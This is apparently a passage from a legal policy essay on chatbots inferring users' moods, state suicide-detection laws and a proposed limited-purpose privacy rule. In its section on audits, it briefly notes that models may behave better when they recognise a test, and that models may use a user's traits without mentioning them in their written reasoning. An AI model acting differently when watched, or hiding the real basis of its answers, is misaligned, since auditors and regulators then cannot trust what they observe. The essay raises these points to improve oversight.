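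| Written reasoning | Whether the text mentions moods and how long the company keeps it | Inferences that the text omits |
| Internal activity | Whether replies, offers or prices change with signs of mood | Whether the model inferred a particular user's mood |

Deletion and storage limits are easiest to check for profiles. An inspector could open an account, mention feeling low, wait for the chatbot to save an entry and then ask the company to delete it. She could search the company's database for the entry and start a new chat to see whether it resurfaces. A duty to delete would achieve little for internal activity, because the activations normally disappear when the reply is finished and the company could largely recreate them from any messages it kept.

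Logs are most useful for hidden labels, because they can show that a label went to an advertising system or an employer. If a label has an uninformative name such as "segment 14", an inspector could work out what it means by submitting gloomy and cheerful test conversations and seeing which ones receive it. But a complete log of mood labels would itself be a history of people's moods. A law could instead require companies to record what kind of inference they made and who received it, without recording the result for each person.

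A model's written reasoning can reveal an inference to a regulator, for example if it contains "the user seems depressed", but the model may also take the user's mood into account without writing it down. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found a simple version of this problem, in which two models sometimes failed to mention a user's age even though their answers showed that they had retained it.

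A rule against representing moods inside a model would be nearly unenforceable and probably undesirable. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model learns to predict human writing partly by representing what people feel, since an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A chatbot without this ability would often misunderstand its users. If companies had to run mood probes on every conversation to prove that they were not inferring moods, the probes would produce the mood scores the law was meant to prevent. Inspectors could avoid this by probing the model only on synthetic or donated conversations.

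For internal activity, the most useful check is an outside test of how the system behaves. An auditor creates pairs of conversation histories that differ only in signs of mood, asks the same question after each, and compares the results. Suppose she creates 1,000 accounts with signs of low mood and 1,000 without, and a shop offers expensive chocolates to 15% of the first group and 10% of the second. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

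√(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The difference of 5 percentage points is more than three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 accounts in each group, the standard error would be nearly 5 points, and she could conclude very little.

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a test of this general kind, although they compared existing conversations instead of matched pairs. They added identical questions to the end of thousands of conversations, including one about what starting salary to ask for. The recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 between conversations, but the largest significant gap between demographic groups was about $571. The topic of the conversation mattered more. For example, conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about job searches led to lower ones.

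This last result matters for anyone who plans to resign. A chatbot might advise her to ask for less money because she has been discussing job applications, whether or not it represents her as someone who wants to leave. A ban on inferring intentions might not cover this, because nobody could show that the model made the inference. A rule against worse treatment could cover it, since an outside test can measure the difference in advice. The company couldn't satisfy such a rule just by instructing the model not to base its advice on any characteristics of the user, because when the researchers tried this, it helped only with political questions.

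Outside tests also have a weakness, because a system may recognise that it is being tested. Dubach reports signs of this in under 1% of real conversations with Claude, far less often than on the coding benchmark. An auditor who sends 2,000 nearly identical messages may therefore see better behaviour than users do. Donated conversations would be harder to recognise as a test, but users would have to let a regulator read them.

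## When safety law requires models to detect distress

A privacy rule that stopped companies from inferring users' moods would conflict with newer laws that require chatbot companies to look for users who may be suicidal. New York and California passed such laws in 2025, and many other states followed in 2026. Most of these laws cover only what users express, which limits the conflict, but it grows when a company looks beyond a user's words or keeps what it finds. A legislature could allow detection for immediate help and forbid nearly every other use of the result, though the ban would need an exception for emergencies.

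### The words of the state laws

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 chatbot laws enacted in 15 states by late August. A later edition from the Future of Privacy Forum counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Many of the enacted laws concern companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), every companion chatbot law enacted by mid-year required a protocol for responding when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island added violence towards others, and Georgia and Washington added self-harm related to eating disorders.

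The wording determines how much a company has to infer.

| Law | Operative words | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm expressed by a user" | Reasonable efforts to detect, then a referral to a crisis service |
| California, 2025 | "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | A referral to a crisis service |
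| Connecticut, 2026 | "clearly showing a risk of suicide, self-harm, or imminent physical violence" | Detection by "evidence-based methods", then a referral |

The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), and the California wording from the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The Connecticut wording comes from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis written shortly before the governor signed the bill. Oregon also requires companies to detect suicidal ideation and lets users sue, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

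A user who writes "I want to kill myself" has disclosed her state of mind, and the company only has to respond. If she writes "everyone would be better off without me", the chatbot has to interpret her words, but she has still hinted at how she feels. New York's law probably covers both messages. Connecticut's might not cover the second, because a company could argue that it doesn't clearly show a risk. None of the three provisions requires a company to infer despair from behavior that doesn't express it, such as asking for recipes at three in the morning.

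California's law is the least clear about inference. From July 2027, companies must report each year on their protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation by users", and they must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law doesn't define those methods. A clinician would often start by asking the patient whether she is thinking of ending her life, and a chatbot could do the same. The user could then decide what to disclose, which she can't do when software scores her messages without telling her.

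The legislature did limit what companies have to record. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have made them report how often they detected suicidal ideation. The enacted law instead requires them to report how often they referred users to a crisis service, and the report may not contain personal information. A company can count the referral messages it displays without keeping a list of the people who saw them.

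### Emotional dependence and age

Connecticut's law restricts AI companions that foster "inappropriate emotional dependence" in minors, for example by isolating a child from family or friends. The duty applies to what the chatbot writes, so the company doesn't have to measure how attached each child has become. It might want to anyway, because the law doesn't define the phrase.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interaction. Providers would have to be able to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, while protecting their privacy, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The duty to assess emotions goes well beyond the American laws because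 it applies even when the user has not expressed a wish to die. A provider could hardly meet it without monitoring ordinary conversations. Later versions of the rules may word these duties differently.

Duties to protect children can also require companies to infer whether a user is a minor. California's extra duties apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, so a company that never tries to find out has few extra duties. Connecticut's apply if the company has "reason to believe" that the user is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that this standard may require companies to consider contextual signals they might otherwise have ignored, such as a user's mention of homework.

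New York chose a different method in a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. From January 2027, it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists shutting down the chatbot and destroying data among the possible penalties. Providers must check users' ages before offering these features. They must support several methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification, and delete the age data afterwards, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. An age check like this can be intrusive, but it doesn't require continuous analysis of a user's conversations.

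### What companies say they detect

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a crisis in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The categories overlap, and OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. The figures are estimates based on OpenAI's detection methods, not counts of people assessed by a clinician.

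OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate with the estimates. That rate matters because if 0.15% of users are in danger, even a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be wrong about roughly seven of every eight people it flagged. Clinicians also disagree about these conversations. When OpenAI asked them to judge whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, they agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time.

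The response to a detection depends on the danger. ChatGPT may suggest a crisis line or encourage the user to contact someone she trusts. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it announced that if a teenage user was suicidal, it would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

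Anthropic said in December 2025 that a small model scanned conversations on its Claude app for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and that a banner then directed the user to support. Both companies may have changed their practice since making these statements in 2025.

OpenAI also began predicting users' ages in January 2026. Its system considers how long an account has existed, how someone uses it over time, and what times of day they are usually active. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, she can verify her age with a selfie. The hours when the woman in the running example writes could therefore influence guesses about both her age and her mood. Age is hard to infer from chats, at least for the older model that Zaman and Garimella tested. A company that errs towards treating people as teenagers will protect more children but also ask more adults for selfies.

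### The privacy objection and the safety reply

A company has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few users in danger. The results would be valuable to an insurer or an employer, and the company might find other uses for a system it had to build. People who know that software scans their conversations for signs of suicide risk may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell.

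Liability can also push companies to detect distress, even when no law explicitly requires it. New Jersey's A5607, a bill introduced in October 2026, would make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companions and was still before an Assembly committee in mid-November. A company facing such liability would have good reason to monitor every conversation closely and keep evidence that it did. Reclaim the Net raises the privacy question in its headline, *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*

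The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, nevertheless supports the bill. EPIC helped write the model legislation behind it and testified that the bill would limit companies' ability to exploit users' data. The bill would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, ban their sale, and generally bar companies from keeping them for more than two years. In written testimony that Giella quotes, EPIC also warned of "devastating harms" from chatbots, including suicide and unhealthy emotional attachment.

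*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes one of the cases behind these laws, that of a girl named Juliana who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. That sequence does not establish what caused her death, or that a detector would have prevented it. But if a child told a chatbot she wanted to die and the company ignored it, the company could hardly defend itself by citing her privacy. The chatbot has to process her words to answer them, so recognising the danger in them requires no new data.

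This is a strong argument for detecting distress and responding to it, but a much weaker one for keeping a record, because a crisis line message helps the user just as much if the company doesn't store the score that triggered it.

### A rule that limits the purpose

A limited-purpose rule would permit the inference and restrict what follows. It might provide that:

- a company may analyse a conversation for signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence in order to help at once;
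- it may use the result only to adjust the reply, offer a crisis service or, in serious cases, alert a trained reviewer;
- it must delete the result when the response is complete, and may keep only totals that identify nobody;
- it may not use the result for advertising, pricing or any other purpose, or disclose it to anyone else.

The closest existing text is the model legislation behind the New Jersey bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026). It defines profiling as processing that detects and classifies someone's personality and behavioural characteristics, and allows it only where needed to fulfil a user's express request. The definition excludes processing chat logs "for purposes of user safety", so a company could look for signs that a user is suicidal without asking first.

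However, the exclusion may cover the distress score as well as the detection that produces it. The model bill limits how a company may use classifications "created through profiling", but a distress score from a safety system would not come from profiling as the bill defines it. The bans on selling data and on using it for advertising refer to chat logs, and a score is arguably not a chat log. A company could claim that it may sell a list of distressed users, though not their messages. A court might well reject this, since the company has to process the messages to produce the list. The bill could remove the doubt with a sentence that applies the same bans to anything a safety system infers.

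Deletion is harder to reconcile with some safety duties. If a Connecticut user shows signs of danger again after a first referral, the chatbot must also refer her to mental health services consistent with clinical best practice. If this happens in a new conversation, the company has to know about the first occasion. By contrast, New York's new law bars companions for minors from using information about a user's health or well-being that they acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The firm's description does not make clear whether a separate safety system could still use such information.

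A legislature could compromise by letting the company keep, for perhaps thirty days, a marker that records only that a referral was shown, provided advertising systems and staff could not read it. The marker would allow a stronger second response, but a leak would still reveal something sensitive. It also wouldn't help the company notice a slow decline over several months, because that would take a history of the user's moods, which the rule is meant to prevent.

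A company can delete the result without destroying the evidence for a later lawsuit, because the messages usually remain in the user's account. A court could read them and judge whether the company should have responded. But the company could also analyse them again, so the rule has to forbid both keeping the first result and repeating the inference for another purpose.

### A false alarm

The woman in the running example is tidying her project notes at three in the morning and writes, "This project will be the death of me." The detector flags the message, and the chatbot asks whether she is safe and mentions a crisis line. She says she is only tired and goes back to her notes.

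Under the limited-purpose rule, she loses a few seconds and perhaps feels slightly insulted. The score is deleted, and her employer never learns of it. Without the rule, "possible suicide risk" might remain in her profile, and an insurer or employer who obtained it would probably not see her explanation. The rule also permits the analysis only for the listed dangers, so the company could not use it to find out that she plans to resign.

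False alarms can still do harm under the rule if the company's response is drastic. Companies should therefore need stronger evidence for more drastic responses.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Reasonable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler reply | Almost none | Weak signs of distress |
| A question or a crisis line message | Brief annoyance | Words that could express suicidal thoughts |
| A person reads the conversation | A stranger sees private messages | Strong signs of imminent danger |
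| A call to the emergency services | An unwanted and possibly dangerous visit | A trained reviewer's judgement that someone may soon die or suffer serious injury |

If all four responses used the same threshold, a system would either fail to offer crisis lines to people who need them or send the police to people who don't need police help.

### A call to the police

Suppose a user writes that she has swallowed a large number of tablets, refuses to call anyone and then stops answering. The company knows her billing address. A complete ban on disclosure would stop the company from sending an ambulance there, which is very hard to defend. The ban would be just as hard to defend if a man named the person he intended to kill that evening.

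The rule therefore needs an emergency exception. A trained person, not just a model, would have to read the relevant messages and conclude that death or serious injury was likely without outside help. The company could then disclose what responders need, such as a location and the nature of the danger, but not the rest of her chat history. It would call for medical help where that was enough, and tell her afterwards what it had disclosed. It would also have to keep a record of the call so that others could check whether it was justified.

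The exception has to stay narrow. If companies called the police about one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, they would make 1,200 calls a week. Some would be about novelists who had asked how long an overdose takes. Officers who arrive expecting violence may frighten or injure someone, and users who hear of such visits may hide their suicidal thoughts from chatbots.

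The company can't control what the police do with the information. An officer called to prevent a suicide might find messages about illegal drugs and start an investigation. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would require a wiretap warrant before the government could compel access to chat logs, but that requirement doesn't address logs a company volunteers. A legislature could bar prosecutors from using information from an emergency call against the person the call was meant to help. It would probably have to treat threats to others differently, since the messages may be the main evidence of the crime.

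### Where the rule fits in privacy law

A privacy rule that applies only to neural data would allow a chatbot to detect distress in text, but it would also allow the company to sell the result.

Under the GDPR, a suicide risk score is almost certainly health data, so the company needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing it. The company could ask for explicit consent, but the people most in need of help may refuse. The exception for emergencies in which a person cannot consent is a poor basis for scanning millions of conversations to find out who is in danger. The exception for important public interests fits better because it requires a statute, which could also set the limits on storage and disclosure. A content-based privacy law can therefore accommodate a duty to detect distress if the legislature passes such a statute.

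Rights over inferences are less useful here. If the company deletes a score within minutes, nobody can usefully ask to see or correct it. A right to object is more difficult, because a suicidal user could use it to switch detection off. An adult might reasonably have that choice for the separate scanning system, as long as the chatbot still responded to what she told it directly. Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirement that companies justify inferences in advance suits detection well, because a regulator could examine a company's error rates before the system reached the public.

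The rule most resembles use-based regulation, because it treats the same inference differently depending on whether the company uses it to offer help or to sell an advert. A general duty to avoid harm would not be enough, because a company could persuade itself that advertising therapy to people in crisis was good for them. A flat ban on advertising rules out that argument. The rule also depends on content, because the legislature has to list the dangers that a company may look for.

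A ban on emotion inference at work would also need to allow distress detection. The EU's narrow safety exception shows how a legislature might do this without letting employers monitor general wellbeing. If an employee tells a chatbot on her work laptop that she wants to die, the chatbot should be able to give her a crisis line number at once, without her manager finding out.
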